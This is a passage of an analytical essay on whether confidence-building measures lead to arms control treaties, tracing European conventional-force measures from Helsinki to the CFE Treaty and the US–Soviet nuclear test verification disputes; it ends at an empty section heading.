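# Confidence-building measures as a first step toward arms control: the historical record and its limits for emerging technologies

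## What confidence-building measures are and how they are supposed to lead to treaties

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps rival states take to inform or observe each other, in order to reduce fear and misreading without limiting weapons. A government might warn its neighbour before a large military exercise, or invite the neighbour's officers to watch. Arms control goes further and sets agreed limits on the development, testing, number, deployment or use of weapons. Governments used CBMs before they had a name for them. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference on European security in 1975.

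Many diplomats have hoped that CBMs would prepare the ground for treaties. Under the UN General Assembly's draft *Text submitted by Drafting Group D* (1982), states would take such measures "as a contribution to preparing for further progress in disarmament". Fisher, in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, describes CBMs as modest precursors to "structural" arms control, meaning limits on the forces themselves. The full claim, or "the sequence", is that openness comes first and binding limits follow because of it. The causal part of this claim is the hardest to establish.

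Governments have never all agreed that CBMs should come first. The guidelines that the United Nations (1988) endorsed describe CBMs as "neither a substitute nor a pre-condition" for disarmament, though they allow that CBMs may create favourable conditions for it. Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002) point out in *Success or Failure?* that the Soviet Union in the 1970s would have preferred to cut troops and weapons before adopting CBMs.

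### Four kinds of measure, and where they stop

The oldest modern kind is the communication link. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, treats it as the first of the East–West CBMs. A second kind is advance notice. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked states to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. States can also exchange data. In 1990, European governments agreed to share their current and planned military budgets. The most intrusive kind is observation or inspection. On-site inspections are visits by foreign inspectors to places where relevant activity may occur, and in 1986 the Soviet bloc for the first time accepted inspections of this kind that the host had no right to refuse.

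That 1986 agreement, concluded in Stockholm, also introduced a stricter European term, the confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM). Lachowski and Rotfeld list the four criteria a CSBM had to meet. It had to be politically binding, militarily significant, verifiable where possible, and applicable from the Atlantic to the Urals.

The line between CBMs and arms control is less clear than the definitions suggest. In a 1984 conference paper, the Canadian analyst James Macintosh sorted about a hundred proposals and called CBMs "a variety of arms control measure". His list included caps on the number of large exercises per year, bans on bringing attack aircraft or bridging equipment into sensitive areas, and even zones free of nuclear delivery vehicles. A cap on exercises is a borderline case because it restricts what soldiers do but not their weapons. A ban on attack aircraft in a zone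 limits deployment, so it is arms control even when it is called a CBM.

Soviet and East European writers stretched the term in another direction. As Macintosh describes their usage, any treaty, talk, visit or declaration of good intent could count as confidence-building, in trade and culture as well as military affairs. Some friendly contact precedes every treaty, so under this broad meaning confidence-building comes first by definition. The claim that confidence-building measures precede treaties can therefore be tested only with the narrow meaning.

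CBMs also differ from verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. The same visit can serve either purpose. Foreign officers counting tanks at a base, for example, may be checking a treaty limit of 500 tanks or only the host's promise to report how many it has. In the second case, the host can have 900 tanks without breaking any rule, as long as it reports them honestly. States can also verify much without the other side's help, using their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools ("national technical means"), whereas a CBM such as a notice or an invitation requires the other side to act.

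### How openness could produce a treaty

Why would a promise to announce exercises make a limit on tanks more likely? The plainest answer is numbers. A treaty that cuts two armies to a common ceiling needs an agreed count of what each army has now, and negotiators without one can spend years disputing the starting point. States that already exchange figures bring a count to the table, along with some experience of each other's definitions. (Is a tank in storage a tank?)

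A treaty can also adopt inspection rules first used under a CBM. These rules set how many inspectors may come, how soon after a request, what equipment they may bring, and which areas the host may keep closed. Using the rules for visits to military exercises lets the two sides find flaws when a mistake would cause embarrassment rather than leave a treaty violation undiscovered.

Confidence-building measures can also set a precedent for admitting foreign inspectors, which a host government has to persuade its own generals to accept. Once foreign officers have visited an exercise area without causing serious harm, opponents find it harder to argue that inspection is unthinkable. This precedent should matter most in closed states. The most likely example is the Soviet Union's agreement in 1986 to allow on-site inspections.

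CBMs are also supposed to lead to treaties by giving states evidence of each other's intentions. In an early definition that Fisher quotes, Johan Holst and Karen Melander wrote that CBMs convey "credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Announcing military movements and admitting observers would harm a state planning a surprise attack far more than a state with no such plan, so accepting these measures and keeping to them is some evidence that a state is not planning one. Routine notices also show a rival what normal activity looks like, which makes departures from it easier to notice. A government that no longer expects an attack can limit its own forces with less risk.

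This is probably the most popular route and the one with the weakest support. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little indication that the European measures led participants to believe in each other's benign intent. Competitive bargaining over the terms left the transparency incomplete, and attention shifted from the adversary's intentions to its capabilities. Hughes adds that the rules were too inflexible to keep up with technology that changed what counted as a nearby threat. A simpler problem, which Puscas lists among the standard risks of CBMs, is that a state can implement them selectively or use them to deceive.

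Lynn Hansen, whom Macintosh quotes, thought that beginning with trust was "approaching the problem backwards". In Hansen's view, confidence depended on how secure a side was, and the measures that could lead to arms reductions were those that left each side less opportunity to use force aggressively. On this account, a CBM helps by making surprise attack difficult, whatever each side believes about the other's motives.

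Finally, CBMs bring the same officials together repeatedly. In *Confidence Building Measures in the Middle East*, Dewitt (1984) draws on Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When the game is repeated against an opponent who returns like for like, betrayal benefits a player only if the immediate gain exceeds the resulting losses in later rounds. Small, frequent exchanges keep the gain from any one betrayal low and the number of later rounds high. Dewitt expected the resulting habit of reciprocity to make significant arms control agreements between East and West more likely in the long run.

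Some of these routes are much easier to check than others. If a treaty adopted an existing data exchange or inspection protocol, its text will usually show this, and the negotiating record may show when a government first conceded access. Changes in officials' attitudes leave much less evidence.

### The political explanation

Relations between two states may improve for reasons unrelated to confidence-building measures (CBMs), such as a new leader, a settled border, or a crisis that frightened both sides. Better relations make the two states willing both to exchange information and to limit weapons. The CBM and the treaty then both result from the better relations, rather than one causing the other.

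The explanation that improving relations produce both CBMs and treaties is hard to dismiss because it also accounts for their order. Fisher notes that analysts mostly assume CBMs need less favourable conditions than resolving a conflict does. If so, as relations gradually improve, rivals will accept a hotline some years before they accept arms cuts. CBMs would therefore precede treaties even if they did nothing to bring them about.

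In Fisher's account, CBMs between East and West followed crises or political changes. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis. The Helsinki measures followed NATO's 1967 decision to pursue détente alongside defence, West Germany's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, and the 1971 agreement on Berlin. The more ambitious measures of 1990 followed Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy. Fisher judges that the favourable setting and patient style of negotiation were not enough on their own to start the process or advance it, and that nobody has clearly established a causal link between CBMs and the transformation of East–West relations.

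The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of Egypt and Israel. Before President Anwar Sadat went to Jerusalem in 1977, the two countries already had a peacekeeping force and observers between their armies, demilitarised zones, and regular consultation through intermediaries. They signed a peace treaty in 1979. This order of events fits the view that CBMs lead to treaties, but Dewitt, who describes these arrangements, locates the decisive change in Sadat's strategy. In Dewitt's account, Sadat stopped treating the conflict as one in which a gain for either side was a loss for the other, and the climate for arms control and further CBMs existed only after that change.

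A treaty may even produce the confidence that is supposed to precede it, since the United Nations guidelines attribute "particularly high confidence-building value" to measures that directly limit or reduce military potential. Some scholars regard arms as a symptom of political quarrels and argue that states would have to settle those quarrels before they could disarm. *The Purposes of Arms Control* presents this view among several others. It also warns against taking negotiations as proof of goodwill, since states often use them to gain an advantage over a rival.

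Talks on CBMs sometimes survive bad relations, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the political explanation. When the superpowers' nuclear negotiations collapsed in late 1983, the Stockholm talks on CSBMs were the only East–West arms control forum left. Fisher writes that this was largely because European leaders wanted to preserve something of détente. The cause was still political, but it was the worries of allied governments and their voters rather than a thaw between Washington and Moscow.

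### Macintosh and Desjardins

Macintosh's 1984 paper criticises the literature on CBMs and lists nine flaws, the most damaging of which concern psychology. Writers assumed that more accurate information would reduce anxiety, but did not explain how it would overcome mistrust and misperception, which do not arise only from a lack of facts. They also tended to assume that Soviet intentions were benign and misunderstood, although this was in dispute. If a neighbour is preparing to attack, accurate information should make everyone more nervous.

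*Confidence building in the arms control process* (Macintosh, 1996) proposes "a transformation view", in which confidence building is a process and more than a list of measures. In favourable conditions, developing, negotiating and implementing the measures can help change how policymakers on each side see the other, and so change the relationship between the two sides. On this view, the effect on the people involved matters more than the particular information they exchange.

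Desjardins argues in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (2004, first published in 1996) that the whole idea is oversold and that advocates play down the obstacles to meaningful agreements. She concludes that CBMs take as much effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states and can fail just as easily, while delivering far less. According to Fisher, she also complained that specialists had taken to relabelling all sorts of state initiatives as CBMs, and that the aim had shifted from military security to cooperation for its own sake, which might lead states to pursue the process at the expense of their security.

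The main question is whether negotiating a minor measure changes the negotiators. If it does, three years spent on the rules for observing an exercise help prepare for a treaty; otherwise, they only take time away from negotiating one. Macintosh's position is hard to refute unless the favourable conditions are specified in advance, because any failure can otherwise be blamed on unfavourable conditions. Desjardins's position is easier to check against cases. It also weakens the political explanation, because if a CBM is as hard to negotiate as a treaty, a gradual thaw gives no particular reason for the CBM to come first.

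### Four questions for any case

The order of events does little to show whether confidence-building measures lead to treaties or the political explanation is right. A fair test has to look for evidence that we would expect under only one of these explanations.

1. Did openness come first? If a treaty arrived without it, CBMs are not necessary. If it did come first, very little follows yet.
2. Did the treaty reuse the data or procedures of the earlier measures? This is the best positive evidence available, because a shared political cause would not by itself put an old inspection rule into a new treaty.
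3. Did the talks stall for want of information? If negotiators were stuck on numbers or access and moved once they had them, openness did some work. If they were stuck on who should cut more, it could hardly have helped.
4. What else changed at the time? New leaders, money troubles, a war or a new weapon may explain the treaty without any help from CBMs.

If a treaty adopted data from confidence-building measures after a long dispute over data, and the same leaders were still in power, that would strongly support the idea that such measures lead to treaties. A treaty that arrived with a new government and built its own inspection system from scratch would suggest that political change led to the treaty. Most real cases fall between these two, and for them the second and third questions deserve more weight than the first.

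### When the information is itself the prize

All of this assumes that states can be open without weakening themselves. Telling a rival that 30,000 troops will exercise near a certain town next month does little harm, because the troops are as useful afterwards as before. Proprietary knowledge, by contrast, consists of designs, methods, data or know-how whose value to a firm or state depends on rivals not having them. A rival who learns it during an inspection keeps it. Access that proves compliance may therefore also reveal something a rival can exploit (the transparency–security trade-off).

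Cold War governments faced a milder form of this problem. According to Lachowski and Rotfeld, when President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial inspection, or "Open Skies", in 1955, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to legitimise espionage. A treaty on the idea followed only in 1992. The Soviet Union had some reason to be wary of Western openness proposals, since NATO's stated objectives in 1983, which Hughes reproduces, included reducing the ability of Eastern countries "to maintain secrecy". Still, a photograph of an airfield does not show anyone how to build a bomber, whereas a visit to a chemical plant, a biotechnology laboratory or an AI company might teach a competitor something it can use. The owner may also be a private firm with no stake in the treaty. People expect CBMs to come early because they expect them to require little sacrifice. With these technologies, exchanging information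 could require the greatest sacrifice of any step, and a state might sensibly prefer a limit that it can honour without opening the laboratory.

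## Conventional forces in Europe: from notice of manoeuvres to limits on tanks, 1975–1990

Europe is the standard success story for confidence-building measures. States agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to give notice of large military manoeuvres, and at Stockholm in 1986 to allow inspections. In 1990 the members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact agreed to remove tens of thousands of tanks, guns and aircraft. For most of that period the two alliances also negotiated directly over troop cuts, but those talks failed.

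### Fifteen years of counting soldiers

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks opened in Vienna in October 1973. They dealt with the armies in Central Europe (the two Germanies, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia). Brady (1981) writes in *Negotiating European Security* that neither side entered the talks with a clear strategy. The Soviet Union agreed to them so that the West would attend the Helsinki conference. The Nixon administration used them to hold off senators who wanted to bring American troops home without any Soviet cuts in return.

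NATO proposed that each side reduce its ground troops to about 700,000. It put the Warsaw Pact's strength at 925,000 and its own at 777,000. The Pact gave no figure until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have had to cut 105,000 troops by its own count, or more than 260,000 by NATO's updated count.

Part of the gap may have come from different definitions. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted people doing jobs that normally belong to ground forces. NATO asked for figures division by division to find where the two counts differed. The Pact's negotiators replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised. Both sides updated their data in 1980, and the gap was still about 150,000 people.

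Better information would probably have helped these talks less than one might expect. In June 1978 the Pact accepted the 700,000 ceiling on condition that NATO accepted the Pact's own figures, so the argument over numbers was also about which side would give up more. The two sides also disagreed about the West German army, which made up nearly half of NATO's forces in the area and which the Pact wanted to limit separately. Bluth, working from newly available archives, found that the Pact was trying to keep its advantages and hold down West German military strength.

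In December 1979, NATO proposed confidence-building measures at the Vienna talks, combining a small first cut in troops with notice of troop movements, observers, inspections and an exchange of information. The Warsaw Pact had called negotiated verification an excuse for spying. By 1980 it was willing to discuss "special procedures" to guarantee that withdrawn troops stayed away, but it proposed none. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

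### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The Helsinki measures came about partly because of the MBFR talks in Vienna. According to Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building*, neutral and non-aligned states resented their exclusion from those talks and insisted that the Helsinki conference produce more on security than declarations of principle. Neither superpower was enthusiastic, and the 1975 terms were weak. The 1986 terms, which appear in full in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, were much stricter.

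| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops (5,000 for amphibious landings and parachute assaults) |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
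| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European border | Everything west of the Urals |

States kept the Helsinki promises grudgingly. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, gives the totals in an article for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference. Between 1975 and 1986, governments announced 72 large manoeuvres and admitted observers to 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. They also announced 53 smaller exercises and admitted observers to 19 of them.

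In 1981 the Soviet Union was able to frighten Poland with military exercises while staying close to the letter of the agreement. That spring, while the Solidarity movement was challenging the communist government, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised on Polish territory. The Pact gave no notice, saying that fewer than 25,000 troops were taking part. In the autumn the Soviet Union announced another manoeuvre but left out the number of troops, apparently about 100,000, and gave as its location an area roughly as large as Poland. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, calls the Soviet bloc's conduct formally correct but contrary to the spirit of Helsinki.

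The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and NATO proposed a list of concrete measures within a week. The delegates argued for eighteen months about whether to adopt such measures or to issue declarations against the use of force, which the Soviet side preferred. On-site inspection was the hardest point. Oleg Grinevsky, a Soviet negotiator, recalls in the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations* that he suggested accepting one or two inspections a year. He also recalls that in December 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev met each of his arms control negotiators alone and told them he wanted real reductions. The Soviet Union accepted inspection in the late summer of 1986, and the conference stopped its clock on 19 September so that it could finish three days late. Soviet generals had opposed inspection, and Lundin writes that the military establishments of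 several countries strongly resisted it.

A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and a dispute over the reasons for the request could not delay the inspection. Four inspectors then had 48 hours to examine the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host could keep them out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors could therefore see whether a division was on manoeuvres, but they could not enter its barracks to count the tanks.

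The rules also left a large gap for alerts, which are exercises held without warning the troops involved. A state had to announce an alert only as it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek points out that a government could still stage large alerts during a crisis to intimidate a neighbour, much as the Soviet Union had used exercises against Poland.

American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Richter judges that year's visits favourably, writing that visitors could confirm that hosts were complying and that the first professional contacts between the two sides' soldiers "helped to develop mutual trust". This fits Macintosh's view that the process changes its participants, but one officer's retrospective impression is weak evidence for that view. The behaviour is better documented than the trust. The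 Soviet Union, a closed military state, let foreign officers fly over its exercises at 36 hours' notice without disastrous results.

### The figures come out

In July 1988 the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers discussed whether to publish their force numbers. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* records the Soviet minister, Dmitry Yazov, concluding that "we can no longer hide anything". He said the West already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He warned that Western intelligence would notice if the published figures were too low, and that figures that were too high would be "checked on the spot".

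This is among the best evidence that openness helped. It shows a Soviet minister, Yazov, arguing for honest numbers partly because foreigners would come and check them. It supports the claim only in part, since his argument relied just as much on Western intelligence, which needed no Soviet cooperation. He was probably thinking of inspectors under a future treaty, because the Stockholm inspectors could not count tanks in barracks.

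On 30 January 1989 the Pact published figures that gave it 59,470 tanks, more than the 51,500 NATO had estimated. The ministers still claimed "rough parity". The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* attributed this result to the Pact's method, which included navies, where NATO was stronger, and counted guns from 75 millimetres upwards, where NATO started at 100. A European diplomat told the paper that the data would probably not be crucial, because NATO now cared more about agreeing limits and ways of checking them. American officials were more hopeful, and one called the numbers "in the right ballpark" in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

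By then the negotiators had also changed what they were counting. In MBFR they had counted soldiers, which the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* calls the principal "currency" of those talks. For the new talks NATO proposed to limit equipment, which a senior US official described as easier to verify. Two inspectors will usually agree on how many tanks are in a shed, but whether a conscript who builds roads belongs to the ground forces depends on the counting rule. The negotiators still had to settle which vehicles counted as tanks, but that was a smaller problem than the one in MBFR. This change, which was not a confidence-building measure, probably did as much as the new data to get round the old dispute.

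An exchange of information on the organisation and location of forces should have supplied an agreed count, but it came too late. NATO had asked for one in 1984, but the Stockholm Document did not include it, and states adopted it only in the Vienna Document of 17 November 1990, two days before they signed the treaty. The Vienna Document required each government to send the others a yearly account of its forces and military budget, and to accept visits by foreign officers to check it. It also set up a communications network and a procedure by which a state could demand an explanation of "unusual military activity" nearby. Lachowski notes that, at the request of the Soviet Union's own allies, the document also allowed any state to inspect any other, including members of its own alliance.

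### The treaty

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances on five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. The ceilings below come from the broadcaster RFE/RL, and the removals come from a history of the American inspection effort on the Federation of American Scientists website.

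| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance | Removed by all parties by November 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | More than 19,200 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 9,800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 18,600 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 2,200 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 370 |

States removed most kinds of equipment by destroying or converting it, but they could also reclassify some items or put them on display. The treaty gave them 40 months to dispose of their excess, with a quarter due in the first stage, another 35 per cent in the second and the rest in the third. Belarus missed its target, but the Federation of American Scientists history reports that both groups of states were under every ceiling by November 1995. Inspectors had made more than 2,500 visits by then.

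Inspectors first had 120 days to check each state's declared holdings. They could then watch the reductions, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the host could neither refuse these visits nor limit their number. A host could refuse a demand to inspect an undeclared site, but the Federation's *Inspections and Verification* says it then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the site held no weapons limited by the treaty.

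The Soviet army prepared for the treaty by moving more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area before the signing, more than all the parties together removed in the following five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the data that governments exchanged shortly after signing surprised NATO because they left the Eastern states with only 34,665 items to reduce. Thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles were in Asian units and depots beyond the Urals, where nobody had a right to inspect or limit them. The transfers still served one purpose of the treaty, since a tank in Siberia cannot take part in a surprise attack on West Germany. They also show that the signatories concluded the treaty without a shared understanding of how much each side had.

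### What the treaty took from the earlier measures

The clearest thing CFE inherited from the CBM negotiations was its geographic zone. MBFR had covered only Central Europe, so a Soviet division could leave the area by withdrawing a few hundred kilometres and come back quickly. In 1983 the states preparing for the Stockholm CBM negotiations, including the Soviet Union, agreed to extend the zone to the Urals. CFE used the same eastern boundary, and according to the Federation of American Scientists history, this definition had "significant implications" for the treaty.

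Inspection practice also carried over, though less completely. Parts of CFE adopted the Stockholm principle that a host could not refuse an inspection. Bange, in *A Swan Song*, traces another Stockholm rule into the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles: the state where the weapons stood had to arrange for the inspections, even when the weapons belonged to an ally. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, American teams' briefings for CFE visits included findings from inspections under the Vienna Document. Those findings helped the teams carry out the treaty, but they cannot explain why governments signed it. Stockholm provided no model for the most intrusive part of CFE, entering bases to count weapons, because its rules allowed hosts to close those places to inspectors.

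Negotiators also tried and failed to include CBM-type measures in the treaty. NATO wanted 42 days' notice before a state called up 40,000 or more reservists, monitored storage for some equipment, and a limit of one exercise above 40,000 troops every two years. But time ran out before the November 1990 summit, and the Soviet threat was already fading. Darilek concludes that governments found it easier to give up weapons than to accept limits on what they could do with the ones they kept, which casts doubt on the idea that CBMs are the easy first step.

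### Gorbachev and the end of the Warsaw Pact

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men, more than a tenth of its army, and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The CFE talks had not yet opened, and he asked for no Western cuts in exchange. The encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty* calls Gorbachev's reforms the main reason the treaty was possible and cites his willingness to overrule his General Staff to end a costly standoff.

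Two years of inspections may have made the unilateral cuts easier to defend in Moscow. But Gorbachev was willing to make those cuts without a treaty, so he did not need much preparation to sign one.

The speed of the talks also suggests a political cause. In February 1989 American officials expected a full agreement to take three to four years. They already knew about the Stockholm inspections, the Pact's new data and Gorbachev's cuts, so their estimate allowed for these. The talks opened in March and took twenty months. The officials could not have allowed for the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe that autumn. By the time the treaty was signed, NATO and Warsaw Pact members were jointly declaring that they were no longer adversaries. Zellner and Dunay remark in *When the Past Meets the Future* that one might have called the treaty a relic on the day it was signed.

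Darilek, who is sympathetic to CBMs, sees "no clear, direct connection" between the two earlier agreements and CFE, and ties the reductions far more closely to the revolutions in the East. Still, he finds it hard to imagine these opponents cutting forces before adopting CBMs. Lachowski also gives the main credit to political change, but allows that CBMs may have been a catalyst.

In the decade before Gorbachev, Europe had both CBMs and talks on troop cuts, but no treaty. Once the Soviet leadership changed, stronger CBMs and the treaty followed within six years. This rough comparison suggests that CBMs of the Helsinki kind were not enough by themselves. It cannot show whether Gorbachev would have reached the same treaty without Stockholm. He might well have done so, though perhaps more slowly and with weaker inspection, because his negotiators would have had to persuade the generals to accept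 the area covered and inspections they could not refuse at the same time as the cuts.

### The decline

CFE set limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. As its former members joined NATO, the original balance between the alliances no longer applied. In 1999 the parties agreed on an adapted treaty with limits for each country, but NATO governments would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force. Russia complained that neither version covered the Baltic states. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022), Russia also found the inspections too intrusive and obstructed them when it could. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023. The United States and most of its allies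 then suspended their participation, and other parties followed. By the end of 2025, Armenia and Azerbaijan were the only parties that had neither suspended participation nor withdrawn.

The Open Skies Treaty, which allows its members to inspect each other from the air, has lost its two largest members. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty still applies to the remaining members, but it no longer allows flights over the two countries it was chiefly meant to open to inspection.

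In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia what its troops were doing near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. Darilek had written that an attacker's refusal of an inspection would itself be a warning. Russia's silence was also a warning, but it added little because satellite images had been showing the build-up for months. Russia stopped sending its yearly data in 2023. As of 2026, it is still a member of the OSCE, and the latest version of the Vienna Document, from 2011, formally remains in effect.

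The order of these failures supports the political explanation. If arms cuts need better relations than CBMs do, they should also fail first when relations worsen. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 but kept exchanging data and receiving inspectors under the Vienna Document for more than a decade. The measures seem to have advanced as relations improved and failed as they worsened, and there is little sign that years of notices and visits slowed the decline in relations.

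The physical cuts have proved harder to reverse than the gains in confidence. When Russia stopped sending data, its neighbours lost their up-to-date official account of its forces, and the reassurance of earlier years no longer helped them. No later Russian government can restore the tanks that were scrapped, but equipment that escaped the treaty remained available. For its war in Ukraine, Russia has refitted old Soviet tanks from depots, including some east of the Urals, where the Soviet army sent many tanks before the treaty was signed.

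## US–Soviet nuclear agreements: test limits that needed joint experiments and missile limits that did not

While dozens of governments negotiated over European armies, the United States and the Soviet Union held separate talks about nuclear tests and missiles. They agreed to limit missiles in 1972, although the Soviet Union disclosed almost nothing. They argued about test inspections for three decades. The US Senate approved a test limit signed in 1974 only after scientists from each country had measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory.

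### Earthquakes and the number of inspections

A nuclear explosion in the air, under water or in space leaves traces that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion mostly leaves a tremor, which in principle differs from an earthquake's. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so seismometers all around it should first record a push, whereas an earthquake slides two blocks of rock past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Earthquakes also tend to send stronger waves along the Earth's surface, relative to those that pass through its interior. In the late 1950s, however, seismologists could rarely find these differences in the faint record of a small, distant event.

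Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring system for a complete test ban. They concluded that about 170 stations on land and ten on ships could monitor explosions down to about five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). A few months later the United States presented data from new underground tests, which showed weaker signals than the experts had assumed. Many more earthquakes could therefore be mistaken for explosions, and sharing this accurate information set the talks back.

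The United States proposed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors to look for drilling equipment, collapsed ground or radioactive gas. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand from 20 to seven, but the talks stalled because the Soviet Union would accept only three. The two sides had also not agreed on what an inspection would involve.

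The gap between three and seven inspections a year looks too small to have mattered much technically. If 70 tremors a year were ambiguous and inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would give them a one in ten chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and three visits about one in 23. Intelligence could improve both odds. The larger obstacles were Soviet fear of spying and John F. Kennedy's fear of the Senate, where even seven visits would have met opposition. The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites a 1963 American government paper according to which inspectors might indeed bring home information useful for targeting Soviet forces.

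The two governments and Britain then banned the tests they could detect without on-site inspections. According to the National Security Archive (2013), their foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, outlawing tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty left out underground tests, which would have required inspections to verify, and these continued. Neither side had opened its territory beforehand, so the first nuclear test treaty is a clear case of a binding limit without prior openness.

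### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number to the two leaders. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer overnight because the American defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect only in 1976. Until then both sides could test larger designs, and the American ones were two to seven times over the limit.

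Each government planned to check the other with seismometers outside its borders. To turn the size of a tremor into an explosive yield, analysts used an equation of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

They took A and B mainly from American tests in Nevada. The correction was needed because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs seismic waves that the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets through. Without the correction, a Soviet test looks larger than it was. American analysts had known this since the mid-1960s, when the Nevada equation gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

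In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific advisers recommended a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the American government's charge, repeated from 1981 to 1990, that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. They also accuse officials of misdescribing the margin of error. The method was accurate to within a factor of two, and officials claimed this meant the Soviet Union could test at 300 kilotons unnoticed. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 kilotons or below, and about the same chance of registering above 600.

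To remedy this, the treaty required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area, which would have determined the correction. But the Senate had not ratified it, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Although the data might have answered those doubts, the treaty did not require either side to share them before ratification, and they did not arrive until June 1988.

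Both governments said throughout these years that they were keeping to the limit. Whatever restraint they showed did not require a joint experiment, but the Reagan administration made one a condition of ratification.

### Seismologists without a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of government seismologists, to work out how countries could share seismic data. The group had no power to set limits. By 1978 it had proposed a worldwide network of about 50 stations. It tested the exchange in 1984 with 37 countries, again in 1991, and from January 1995 in a trial that ran during negotiations on a comprehensive test ban.

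American and Soviet officials found it harder to place instruments in each other's countries. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union agreed within months. By then, van der Vink and Paine report, the United States could no longer supply the equipment because it had tightened its controls on technology exports after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

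A private group managed it seven years later. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Kazakh test site. More stations followed in Kazakhstan and around the Nevada site. The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests, so there were no Soviet explosions to record. When it resumed testing in 1987, it had the American instruments switched off during the explosions. The project still showed that foreigners could work near a secret site without a diplomatic incident, and it produced data on how well the local rock carries seismic waves. Paine worked for the Council, which may have influenced his account of the government's motives.

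### Measuring each other's bombs

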